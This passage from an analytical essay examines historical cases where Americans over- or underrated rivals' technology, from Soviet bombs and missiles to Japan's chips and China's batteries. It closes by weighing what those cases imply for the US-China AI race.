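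The analysts then estimated the Soviet schedule from the American one. In June 1947 they thought the Soviets had, at most, enough uranium metal for a small experimental reactor like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans tested a bomb 31 months after first running that reactor. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called "the absolute lower limit" for the date of a Soviet bomb.

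The American timetable matched the pace of the Soviet program fairly closely. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and the bomb followed 32 months later. Steury nevertheless thinks the timetable was a poor guide, because the Soviets had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The analysts' worst-case date was five months late because they started their count late by the same amount. Their most probable date was nearly four years late, mainly because they were too confident in their assumptions about Soviet ore.

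American analysts had evidence that they were underestimating the Soviet supply of uranium ore. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, when the United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was useful for turning uranium ore into metal, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. In July 1947 three railway cars of it left for a Soviet uranium plant. Shipments of 30 tons a month implied production of up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. At that rate, all the uranium the analysts thought the Soviets had would have run out in less than four years. The analysts concluded that the programme was too big for its ore supply and must be going badly, rather than that the Soviets had more ore.

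In the summer of 1948, American officials raised their estimate of the Soviet Union's uranium supply, and with it the number of bombs they expected it to have by 1955. They did not change their estimated date for the first Soviet bomb, although they had set it so late mainly because they thought the Soviets were short of ore.

After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", measuring from the earliest date it had thought possible. The committee's chairman read out the date the agency had considered most probable, and a Republican senator called it a "very bad mis-estimate". Hillenkoetter was right that the estimates had allowed for an early bomb, but the CIA's head of scientific intelligence had already complained to him of an "almost total failure" and blamed the reliance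 on prewar geology.

### Soviet missiles after the missile gap

When the missile gap turned out not to exist in 1961, American analysts began to count real launch sites, but their forecasts for the next few years were still wrong, some too high and others too low. The table gives the number of Soviet launchers for long-range missiles (ICBMs). The forecasts come from the defence secretary's statement of February 1962, the State Department's *Soviet Military Capabilities and Policies, 1962–1967* (1963) and an October 1963 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, in Foreign Relations of the United States.

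| Forecast made | Forecast for | Launchers expected | Launchers deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1962 | mid-1967 | 350–650 | 570 |
| March 1963 | mid-1964 | 250–325 | about 209 |
| October 1963 | mid-1965 | 250–350 | about 209 |
| October 1963 | mid-1969 | 400–700 | about 1,000 |

The forecasts for 1964 and 1965 were too high because the Soviets had paused their buildup. Garthoff writes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the force levelled off at 209 launchers from 1963 to 1965. Between October 1966 and October 1967 it grew from 340 launchers to 720, already more than the highest figure the agencies had given for mid-1969. By October 1972 the Soviets had 1,527, according to a declassified estimate published by The Black Vault, while the United States had stopped at 1,054.

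The agencies wrote in October 1963 that the Soviets did not "appear to be seeking to match the US" in numbers, which was a fair reading of Soviet behaviour at the time. They also admitted they had trouble understanding why Moscow had built so many shorter-range missiles to aim at Europe.

### Wohlstetter's 51 forecasts

By the early 1970s, many critics of the Pentagon believed that the United States regularly overestimated Soviet forces and then built too many weapons in response. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, Wohlstetter (1974) tested the claim about overestimates by comparing all 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers in the defence secretaries' annual statements from 1962 to 1971 with what the Soviets had deployed. He preferred these statements to the intelligence estimates because they gave precise numbers and because the secretary used them to justify his budget.

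| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts whose midpoint was too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the top of the secretary's range was too low in 42 of the 51 cases. The percentages also make the forecasts look better than they were, because many of the missiles already existed when he made his forecast. If only new launchers count, the Soviets added about three times as many ICBMs and twice as many submarine missiles as the midpoints implied.

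Wohlstetter found that American estimates of the launchers the Soviets had already started to build were within 3 percent of the correct number. Nearly all the error came from judgments about what the Soviets would start next.

He gave two explanations. Officials who had been embarrassed by the missile gap had swung to the opposite extreme, and they had assumed that the Soviets shared a popular American theory of deterrence. According to that theory, a country needed only about 200 missiles to threaten its enemy's cities. The Soviets had about that many in 1964 and 1965. In April 1965 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said there was "no indication" that the Soviets wanted a force as large as America's. When the Soviets kept building, officials predicted that they would soon slow down.

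In a second article, *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), Wohlstetter argued that the United States and the Soviet Union were not in an arms race. American spending on strategic weapons had fallen by a factor of nearly three since the 1950s, while Soviet spending had risen steadily.

### The replies

The magazine *Foreign Policy* published both articles and printed several replies with the second. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, and Jeremy Stone, who ran the Federation of American Scientists, accused Wohlstetter of attacking a claim that nobody had made. He had quoted an unsourced sentence saying that the United States "invariably" set the pace of the arms race. Halperin and Stone found a nearly identical sentence in a book by the physicist Herbert York, but without the word "invariably".

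The better objection from Wohlstetter's critics was that he had counted only missiles and bombers. During the same years, American officials expected Soviet missiles to become accurate, and to carry several separately aimed warheads, sooner than they did. McNamara said in 1967 that China might test a long-range missile that year, but it did not do so until 1973. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary who was generally on Wohlstetter's side, cited an even larger overestimate. He recalled a forecast that the Soviets would deploy about 2,000 long-range interceptors to shoot down American missiles, and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 they had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and no short-range ones.

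Halperin and Stone also called the Soviet missile build-up "a single example", which points to a serious weakness in Wohlstetter's statistics. The secretaries made the 51 forecasts year after year about the same few Soviet programmes, so they do not amount to 51 separate tests. It would be fairer to say that the secretaries made three or four large misjudgments and were slow to correct them.

Paul C. Warnke, another former defence official, replied in 1975 without disputing the figures. He compared the two countries to "apes on a treadmill" and thought that neither could gain anything by having more missiles, as his grandson recounts in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* (Warnke, 2019). George Kistiakowsky, formerly Eisenhower's science adviser, later argued in The New York Review of Books that the government had usually overestimated the Soviet threat, but he conceded that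 American intelligence had "significantly underestimated" the ICBM build-up for several years.

Wohlstetter was right about the missiles, but as his critics said, they were only part of the threat. His work did not justify Team B's further claim in 1976 that the Soviets might have weapons nobody had found.

### Whether the analysts overcorrected

Embarrassment over the missile gap could plausibly have led analysts to forecast too low, but the early forecasts do not fit this explanation well, because they overestimated the Soviet force for 1964 and 1965. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* blames a misreading of Soviet politics. Khrushchev had held down military spending, but the leaders who overthrew him in October 1964 decided to expand almost everything. The analysts did not see how much those leaders would sacrifice the economy to match American missiles. Forecasters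 in 1963 could not have been expected to know that Khrushchev would fall.

The forecasts of 1966 to 1968 are harder to excuse. Officials still expected the programme to level off, even though satellites were by then photographing hundreds of new silos. Khrushchev's fall could explain one wrong forecast, but repeating the error suggests a fixed belief about what the Soviets needed. Overcorrection may well have strengthened that belief.

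According to the CIA history, the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them before. The earlier error was much larger in proportion. Expecting 700 launchers and finding 1,000 is an error of less than a third, while in 1957 the estimators expected up to 500 and there turned out to be four.

### The Zero

The Japanese navy sent a new fighter, the Mitsubishi Zero, into combat over China in the summer of 1940. In its first big air battle that September, 13 Zeros defeated about twice as many Chinese fighters and all returned. Claire Chennault, a retired American officer who was advising the Chinese air force, sent reports to Washington and later complained that the experts there did not believe them. In early 1941 Stephen Jurika, an assistant naval attaché in Tokyo, got into the cockpit of a Zero at an air show and noted the specifications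 on its data plate. By his account, naval intelligence answered that he should be more careful, because a fighter could not weigh so little.

Many American officials believed that Japan made inferior copies of Western aircraft and that its pilots flew badly, but they made no forecast about the Zero fighter that can be checked against a date or a number. Some of this belief was racial prejudice, including a popular theory that Japanese people's eyesight was too poor for flying. On 8 December 1941 Zeros escorted bombers from Taiwan to the Philippines, about 500 miles each way. Many Americans assumed the fighters had come from aircraft carriers, because they knew of no fighter that could fly so far.

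Americans also had a technical reason for disbelief. The Zero's engine produced less than 1,000 horsepower, and an American designer could not have got such range and agility from it while also protecting the pilot. The Japanese designers had left out armour and self-sealing fuel tanks. This made the Zero light, but it also caught fire easily, which American pilots learned to exploit. American analysts underrated the Zero because they imagined how an American would have built it, and they later overrated the Soviet MiG-25 for the same reason.

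Chennault and Jurika told their stories after the war, when both had an interest in showing that they had been right. Not everyone ignored the warnings. The US Navy circulated a description of the Zero to its squadrons in 1941, and one squadron commander, John Thach, responded by working out a defence with matchsticks on his kitchen table. Two American fighters would weave back and forth, so that each could shoot at a Zero chasing the other. His pilots used this tactic successfully at the Battle of Midway in June 1942.

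### Chinese cars, batteries and 5G equipment

In May 2014 Joe Biden, then vice president, challenged graduating Air Force cadets to name one innovative product that had come out of China. They could have named the small camera drones made by DJI, a Shenzhen company that was already a leader in that market. Three years earlier Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, had laughed when a television interviewer suggested the Chinese company BYD as a competitor, but in 2025 BYD sold more fully electric cars than Tesla.

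In *The Tech High Ground* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, describes this attitude as a basic assumption of American policy. He writes that Washington saw China as a "copycat" running the same race a few steps behind, and thought the American lead was durable, "perhaps even self-sustaining". Americans concentrated on making breakthroughs and expected economic and military power to follow, while China concentrated on production and on controlling the materials that everyone else needed.

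According to Sullivan's figures, China now makes more than 70 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and has about three quarters of the capacity to make battery cells. It also built more than 70 percent of the world's electric cars in 2024, counting plug-in hybrids. Huawei and ZTE, its two big telecoms equipment makers, together had about 40 percent of the world market that year, including equipment for 5G mobile networks. No American company makes a full range of 5G network equipment on a comparable scale.

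Sullivan argues that the dismissals proved wrong because a country that gives up manufacturing also loses engineering knowledge. The history of the lithium iron phosphate battery supports his argument. Researchers at the University of Texas developed it in the 1990s, and an American start-up, A123 Systems, tried to mass-produce it with a large federal grant. A123 went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese company bought most of it. Chinese manufacturers kept improving this cheap type of battery until it could power family cars.

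His essay is weaker evidence of what officials believed. It gives no dated forecast that the United States would keep its lead in batteries or cars, and in it he defends industrial policies and export controls that he helped design. American officials were also not complacent about every Chinese company. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that Huawei's equipment could be used for spying, though its warning was about security, not Huawei's skill.

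Nearly two thirds of the world's electric cars were sold in China in 2024, so China's share of electric car production partly reflects demand at home, which the government had subsidised for years. High tariffs also keep Chinese cars almost entirely out of the United States. But the demand in China is itself a success, since almost half the new cars sold there in 2024 were electric, compared with about a tenth in the United States. Ding's rankings had put China far behind the United States at spreading new technology in general, but in this industry it was far ahead.

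### Whether Americans always exaggerate

These cases disprove the claim that Americans always exaggerate, and they make Ding's word "consistently" hard to defend. They don't show which mistake is more common, because they too are a selection of famous errors. Garthoff's history gives a more complete list for the 1950s. Besides the bomber and missile gaps, the agencies overestimated Soviet submarines, fighters and aircraft carriers, but they underestimated Soviet ground forces, uranium production and medium bombers. The armed services' intelligence branches introduced most of these errors. An air force that was simply inflating the threat to get more money would not have undercounted Soviet medium bombers.

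An important cause of both underrating and overrating was that Americans who lacked evidence about a rival asked what they would have done themselves. This led them to predict the Soviet atomic bomb too late and, in the 1960s, to underestimate how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. It had also helped produce the earlier overestimates of Soviet bombers behind the "bomber gap".

People who overrated a rival often had something to gain, such as a weapons contract, a research budget or an election victory. It is harder to find anyone who gained from predicting a late date for the Soviet bomb or from disbelieving Jurika. Those mistakes came more from a low opinion of the rival and from too much confidence that a single obstacle, such as poor uranium ore, would hold it back. The experts who expected Chinese language models to stay years behind were also relying partly on obstacles. The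 missile forecasts of the 1960s are a partial exception, since low numbers were convenient for anyone who wanted to limit American spending.

Halperin and Stone noticed that Americans also tended to underrate and overrate the Soviets at different stages. Americans were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume that they could mass-produce it, and then surprised by how long they kept producing it. The atomic bomb, the missile gap and the build-up of the 1960s fit this pattern well, but Chinese batteries fit only its first and last stages.

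Underrating a rival could also lead officials to overrate it later. Wohlstetter thought the missile gap was partly a reaction to the intelligence agencies' surprise in 1957 at how soon the Soviets could test an ICBM. The same thing had happened after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. In a memorandum of August 1950, the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs that it could use against the United States. According to Garthoff, the Soviets did not yet have a stockpile ready for use.

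## What the cases share and how they differ

The table lists the main warnings that a rival was overtaking the United States. The fifth column gives the time from each warning to the first strong evidence against it.

| Warning | Main evidence | Who stood to gain | What discounted it | Time | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bombers, 1955: 500 or more within a few years | An air show and estimates of factory space | US Air Force | Tail numbers, and how few bombers appeared | About 2 years | False |
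| Soviet missiles, 1957: a commanding lead by about 1961 | Test launches and assumed factory output | Air Force, missile makers, Democrats | Satellite photographs and a spy | 4 years | False |
| Soviet engineers, 1954: two to three times as many graduates | Graduate totals | Physicists and universities | A recount by subject | Over 50 years | Overstated |
| Soviet economy, 1961: larger than America's by 1984 or 1997 | Growth in the 1950s | No clear group | Slower Soviet growth | About 20 years | False |
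| Soviet cybernetics, 1962: computers running whole industries by 1970 | A party programme and scientists' plans | No clear group | American experts who reviewed it | Weeks | False |
| The MiG-25, 1967: fast, agile and long-range | Speed records and photographs | Supporters of the F-15 | A defector's aircraft | 9 years | Overstated |
| Team B's weapons, 1976: a secret submarine detector, and 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | Research spending and assumed factory output | Advocates of an arms build-up | The number of bombers in 1984 | 8 years | Overstated |
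| Soviet beam weapon, 1977 | Satellite images of one site | Beam-weapon researchers | A visit to the site | 15 years | False |
| Soviet laser, 1980s: able to attack satellites | Intelligence on one site | Supporters of missile defence | A visit to the site | Up to 8 years | Overstated |
| Japan's Fifth Generation, 1983: Japan to lead in computing | A research plan | AI researchers and DARPA | The project's results | 9 years | False |
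| Japanese chips, 1987: memory lost, other chips to follow | Market shares | American chip makers | American success in microprocessors | 6 years | Partly right |
| Japanese HDTV, 1988: half of America's share in chips and computers at risk | An industry forecast | American electronics companies | Chip makers that grew without television | 5 years or more | False |
| Chinese engineers, 2005: over eight times as many graduates | Official totals | Universities and employers | A recount by subject and length of course | 2 months | Overstated |
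| Chinese AI, 2017: ahead of America by 2025 | A national plan and fast progress | AI companies and military contractors | Tests of AI models | 8 years | False for 2025, open for later dates |

The cases can help test scholars' explanations for exaggerated fears of decline. They cannot show how often warnings of decline are wrong, because the table leaves out the rivals whom Americans underrated.

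### Groups with a stake and private information

In *Myths of Empire*, the political scientist Jack Snyder explains why great powers so often harm themselves by expanding. Groups such as an army, a navy and an industry each want something the others do not need. They trade support and defend the whole bargain as necessary for the country's survival, and many of them come to believe this claim.

Snyder was writing about conquest, but something similar happened in the American arms build-up of the 1980s. According to Phenomenal World, William Niskanen, one of Reagan's economists, called the defence budget "little more than a stapled package of the budget requests from each service".

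In his chapter for the Cato Institute, Benjamin Friedman puts more emphasis on voters' lack of information. Hardly anyone outside a government can find out where a foreign country keeps its missiles, so voters depend on agencies that may want money to counter those missiles. Checking for themselves would take voters far more effort than it is worth.

Some group clearly stood to gain in 12 of the 14 cases, but this is weaker support for the theory than it seems, because any large programme benefits somebody. A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to check it, but the claim may still be true. American chip makers wanted government help, for example, and they were right that Japan had taken the memory business. Privileged information explains the fears about Soviet weapons well, but it doesn't explain the fears about engineers, because those figures were public.

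Friedman also predicts when exaggeration will go unanswered. When a few groups benefit and millions of taxpayers share the cost, nobody has much reason to object, but another organised group will fight back if the cost falls on it. The 1986 chip agreement fits this well, since computer makers paid more for memory because of its minimum prices and organised against them. Nvidia likewise lost sales because of the controls on chip exports to China and argued against them.

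By the same reasoning, government agencies that compete for money should correct each other's exaggerations. The Army and the Navy did try to correct the Air Force's missile figures in 1960, but their dissents were secret, so the public debate didn't include them.

### Elections, crises and hard times

Elections explain the missile gap better than they explain any other case. A challenger can blame the president for a rival's lead, while the president has strong reason to deny it. Kennedy and Symington both wanted the presidency. After Sputnik, Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator friendly to Boeing, called for a "National Week of Shame and Danger". Eisenhower played down the danger. Carter similarly denied reports of a Soviet beam weapon in 1977, and Trump insisted in 2026 that America was ahead in AI.

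The Pentagon published its frightening booklets about Soviet weapons while Reagan was in office, because he wanted Congress to pay for new American weapons. Elections had little to do with fears of the MiG-25 or Japan's Fifth Generation computer project.

Friedman's broader explanation is that so many committees and agencies share power in Washington that anyone who wants a large change needs a crisis to bring them together. In March 1950, according to Phenomenal World, a congressman told Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, that rearmament could not be sold "without some domestic crisis". The education act of 1958 fits this explanation, since Congress had mostly avoided paying for schools before Sputnik. Friedman thinks such alarms rarely work, in which case the famous ones were more successful than most.

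Warnings may also spread more easily when the country is already in trouble. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik as the United States was entering its worst recession since the 1930s, and fear of Japan peaked after the stock market crash of 1987. In *The Myth of America's Decline* (The Saturday Evening Post, 2014), Josef Joffe writes that there is "always a rational basis" for the anxiety, which then grows into a belief that decline is certain.

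Opinion can swing just as far the other way. The historian Paul Kennedy warned in 1987 that the United States was overstretched. In February 2002, after the quick American victory in Afghanistan, he wrote, "Nothing has ever existed like this disparity of power; nothing" (quoted in The American Interest). Alarms can also start in good economic times, though. The warnings about Chinese AI began in 2017, when the American economy was growing steadily.

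### Secrecy and caution

How long a false warning lasted seems to have depended at least as much on whether anyone had a reason to check it as on secrecy. The warning about a secret beam weapon lasted 15 years, but claims based on public figures lasted longer, about 20 years for Soviet growth and more than 50 for Soviet engineers. The same mistake about Chinese engineers lasted two months because a university team tried to find out where the numbers came from. Part of the delay was also unavoidable, since nobody in 1983 could test a forecast about the 1990s.

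Another explanation is that officials exaggerate out of caution. Friedman (2008), in *The Terrible ‘Ifs’*, argues that American defence policymakers have adopted the precautionary principle, which means acting against a possible harm without waiting for proof. This can be sensible. Suppose a danger has a probability *p* and would do harm *L*, and that preparing for it costs *C* and removes the danger. Preparing is worthwhile when

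pL > C

If the harm from a danger would be 100 times the cost of preparing for it, a probability of just over 1 percent is enough to justify preparing. But an official who prepares for that reason should still tell the public that the danger is unlikely.

Friedman's Cato chapter compares the common mistake to warning beginners on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches with stories of skiers buried in the Rockies. The stories may be true, but they leave out how unlikely an avalanche is on that slope. The political scientist John Mueller, in *Embracing Threatlessness*, likewise blames most alarmism on worst-case thinking. He goes much further than Friedman, saying that Americans eventually exaggerated "every foreign policy threat" they came to accept as significant in recent decades.

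Caution explains Team B fairly well, and the atomic scientists of 1942 even better. But it does not explain why defence secretaries predicted too few Soviet missiles for most of the 1960s, since a cautious official would have predicted too many. Caution about one danger can also create another. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that by rushing to build long-range missiles, the United States hastened the time when a president would have only minutes to decide whether to launch them.

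### Inputs, boasts and racial fear

Most of the warnings relied on inputs or plans, such as factory space, research budgets, graduates or a government programme. Only three relied mainly on a rival's measured achievements: Soviet growth, the MiG-25's speed and Japan's share of the chip market. Even these went wrong when people assumed that Soviet growth would continue for another decade, that the MiG-25 could also turn well, or that Japan would do as well in a different kind of chip.

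Admiration for a rival's schools is an especially persistent version of this mistake. Joffe notes in The Saturday Evening Post that people praised Soviet schools after Sputnik, then Japanese and later Chinese ones, each time for hard work and ruthless competition. Good schools may well help a country in the long run, but they are weak evidence that it is about to overtake another.

Soviet boasts helped cause the alarms about missiles and cybernetics, in the second case through the Communist Party's programme. They cannot explain the alarm about the beam weapon, because the Soviets were hiding the site. According to the Bulletin, the AI expert Missy Cummings fears that a country could fake progress in AI and lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be impossible. A company can hardly fake a model that anyone can download and test, but it can choose flattering tests, as DeepSeek's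 results for its V4 model showed.

Some scholars think racial fear made Americans more likely to believe warnings about Japan and China. They call this fear "Yellow Techno-Peril", a modern form of the "Yellow Peril", the old Western fear that Asian peoples would invade or dominate the West. In their view, Americans directed it first at Japanese technology and then at Chinese AI, and came to see competition between companies as a struggle between civilisations. Robert Noyce, a founder of Intel, said in 1978 that Japanese chip makers were "out to slit our throats".

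The fear has harmed Asian Americans. In 1982 two white men with ties to the Detroit car industry beat to death Vincent Chin, a Chinese American draughtsman, and a witness heard one of them blame Chin for lost jobs. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, and *MIT Technology Review* found that 88 percent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

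Racial fear is a much weaker explanation of why Americans exaggerate. Nine of the 14 warnings were about the Soviet Union. Racial prejudice also helped Americans underrate Japan's Zero fighter, so it can push estimates in either direction. The argument for racial fear relies mostly on selected speeches and articles. Testing it would require comparing how accurately Americans judged Asian and European rivals with similar technology.

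### Whether warnings prevented what they predicted

If Huntington was right that alarms help Americans avoid decline, some forecasts that the table calls false may have been correct at the time. This is a serious objection. Tom Donilon, President Obama's former national security adviser, was still quoting Huntington's essay approvingly in 2014.

Evidence for Huntington's claim in any one case would have to show four things:

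1. The warning was a projection, not an estimate of the rival's current strength.
2. The government acted because of the warning and would not have done so anyway.
3. The action improved American technology or slowed the rival. The best evidence would compare companies or fields that the policy reached with similar ones that it did not.
4. Without the action, the rival would have gone ahead.

Most of the American responses fail the fourth test. For example, the Fifth Generation and the Soviet computer network failed because of internal problems.

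The economy is a harder case. Tim Barker argues in his Phenomenal World essay that the Sputnik scare helped win support for policies that promoted growth. American output per person had grown by just over 1 percent a year under Eisenhower, and the 1960s brought a long boom. The scare may have made Americans richer, but it did not decide which economy was larger. If total American output had grown one percentage point a year more slowly from 1960 to 1980, it would have been about 18 percent smaller in 1980, still well above Soviet output.

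The race to the Moon is the best example of a warning that worked. The Soviet Union really was ahead in space in 1957, and again in April 1961, when Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Kennedy then committed the country to a Moon landing, which Congress probably would not have paid for without a Soviet rival. American astronauts landed in July 1969. But the Soviet Moon rocket failed on all four of its test flights, so the Soviets might not have got there first even without the American program.

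Policy also plausibly changed the outcome in high-definition television, where American regulators' rules favoured digital designs over Japan's. However, the regulators were mainly protecting broadcasters and owners of old sets.

The 1986 chip agreement weakened Japan's hold on the memory-chip market, but only by accident, because it helped South Korean companies. SEMATECH, the research consortium, has not been shown to have contributed to the wider American recovery.

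The controls on chip exports to China are the most plausible current case because they act directly on the rival, but it is unclear whether they pass the fourth test either.

A warning can also help bring about what it predicts. Mateusz, who wrote about the AI race at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that an American Manhattan Project for AGI might provoke a Chinese one. The warning that China was racing would then look accurate, even if it had been wrong at first.

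### How much an alarm should change a forecast

Bayes' rule shows how much an alarm should change someone's estimate that a rival will overtake:

P(overtakes given an alarm) = P(alarm if it overtakes) × P(overtakes) ÷ P(alarm)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that one rival in five goes on to overtake the United States. Americans sound the alarm in 80 percent of the cases in which the rival overtakes and in 60 percent of those in which it does not. Out of 100 rivals, the results would be:

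| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival overtakes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Rival does not overtake | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Of the 64 rivals that cause an alarm, 16, or 25 percent, overtake the United States. A careful person would have put the chance at 20 percent before hearing the alarm, so the alarm raises that estimate by only five percentage points. The increase is small because Americans sound the alarm almost as often for rivals that fail as for rivals that succeed. If they sounded it for only 10 percent of the rivals that fail, there would be 16 correct alarms and eight false ones, and an alarm would raise the estimate from 20 to 67 percent.

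With the original numbers, three quarters of all alarms are false, but this doesn't mean that the next rival is bound to fail. A rival that causes alarm is still slightly more likely to overtake than rivals in general, while only four of the 36 rivals that cause no alarm go on to overtake.

Nobody knows the real percentages, and anyone trying to find them would have to avoid counting repeated claims as independent warnings. For example, dozens of officials said the Soviet Union trained two to three times as many engineers as the United States, but they all relied on the same few studies.

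The evidence behind an alarm is therefore a better guide than the alarm itself. Japan's share of the memory market was strong evidence that American companies had lost their lead in memory, because Japan would have been very unlikely to gain that share otherwise. A Japanese research plan was weaker evidence of future success, because Japan was quite likely to make one whether or not it would succeed.

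### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Many people compare AI with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars mostly agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI, unlike a missile, is useful throughout the economy. Hatz thinks the comparison can still be helpful, since we can learn from why an old policy would fail for AI. Comparing AI with the subjects of old warnings is useful for the same reason, and AI differs from those earlier cases in ways that make some exaggerations harder and others easier.

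Outsiders can test public AI models, which makes false claims easier to catch. Americans waited 15 years to look inside the supposed beam-weapon site, but independent testers can test a new Chinese model within weeks. The tests are still far from perfect. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that people often misjudge it.

Companies keep some AI models private, which recreates some of the uncertainty of 1957. Satellites can photograph a data centre but cannot show what the models inside it can do. Warnings about China could therefore be too strong or too weak, depending on which country's companies are holding back more.

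Private companies also now have much of the information that armed forces had in the Cold War, and they have their own reasons to exaggerate. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) lists competition and data privacy among the areas where talk of a race had helped companies resist regulation. But an AI company, unlike an air force, also has a reason for restraint, because it may lose customers if it says that a cheaper Chinese model is just as good.

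AI is changing fast, which makes every estimate less reliable, whether alarming or reassuring. But people can check forecasts about AI sooner. For two decades, Samuelson could keep postponing the date when the Soviet Union would overtake the United States, while a forecast that China will lead in AI within a year can be tested when the year ends.

The possible advantage of being first matters most because it affects how much harm a correct warning would prevent. If the first country to build superintelligence could permanently dominate the others, even a small chance of a Chinese victory would justify a large effort to prevent it.

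Mateusz separates this argument into three claims: that an AI that gives one country decisive power may be possible in principle, that the United States may be able to build it soon, and that racing to build it may be the best choice even after China reacts. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the others. Mateusz doubts that the United States could build such an AI soon, and points out that it failed to get its way in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite being far more powerful than its opponents. That comparison is not very close, because racing advocates have a much larger advantage in mind.

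Some arguments for racing also resemble what Snyder calls the "paper tiger" image, in which a rival is extremely dangerous but too weak or hesitant to respond. A China determined to dominate the world would probably respond if the United States tried to do so first.

The history of the atomic bomb gives some reason to doubt that being first brings lasting control. The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years but did not gain permanent dominance, and Soviet spies helped to end its monopoly. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that rival AI teams would probably stay close behind even if the leader's security were as good as the wartime bomb laboratory's. The comparison has an important limit, though, because AI already helps to build its successors, which the bomb could not do.

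The precautionary argument does not settle whether to race. A small chance of permanent Chinese dominance would be a reason to go faster, but a small chance of losing control of a superintelligence would be a reason to slow down, and the harm could be at least as great. Rendall and colleagues think a race would increase the risk of losing control.
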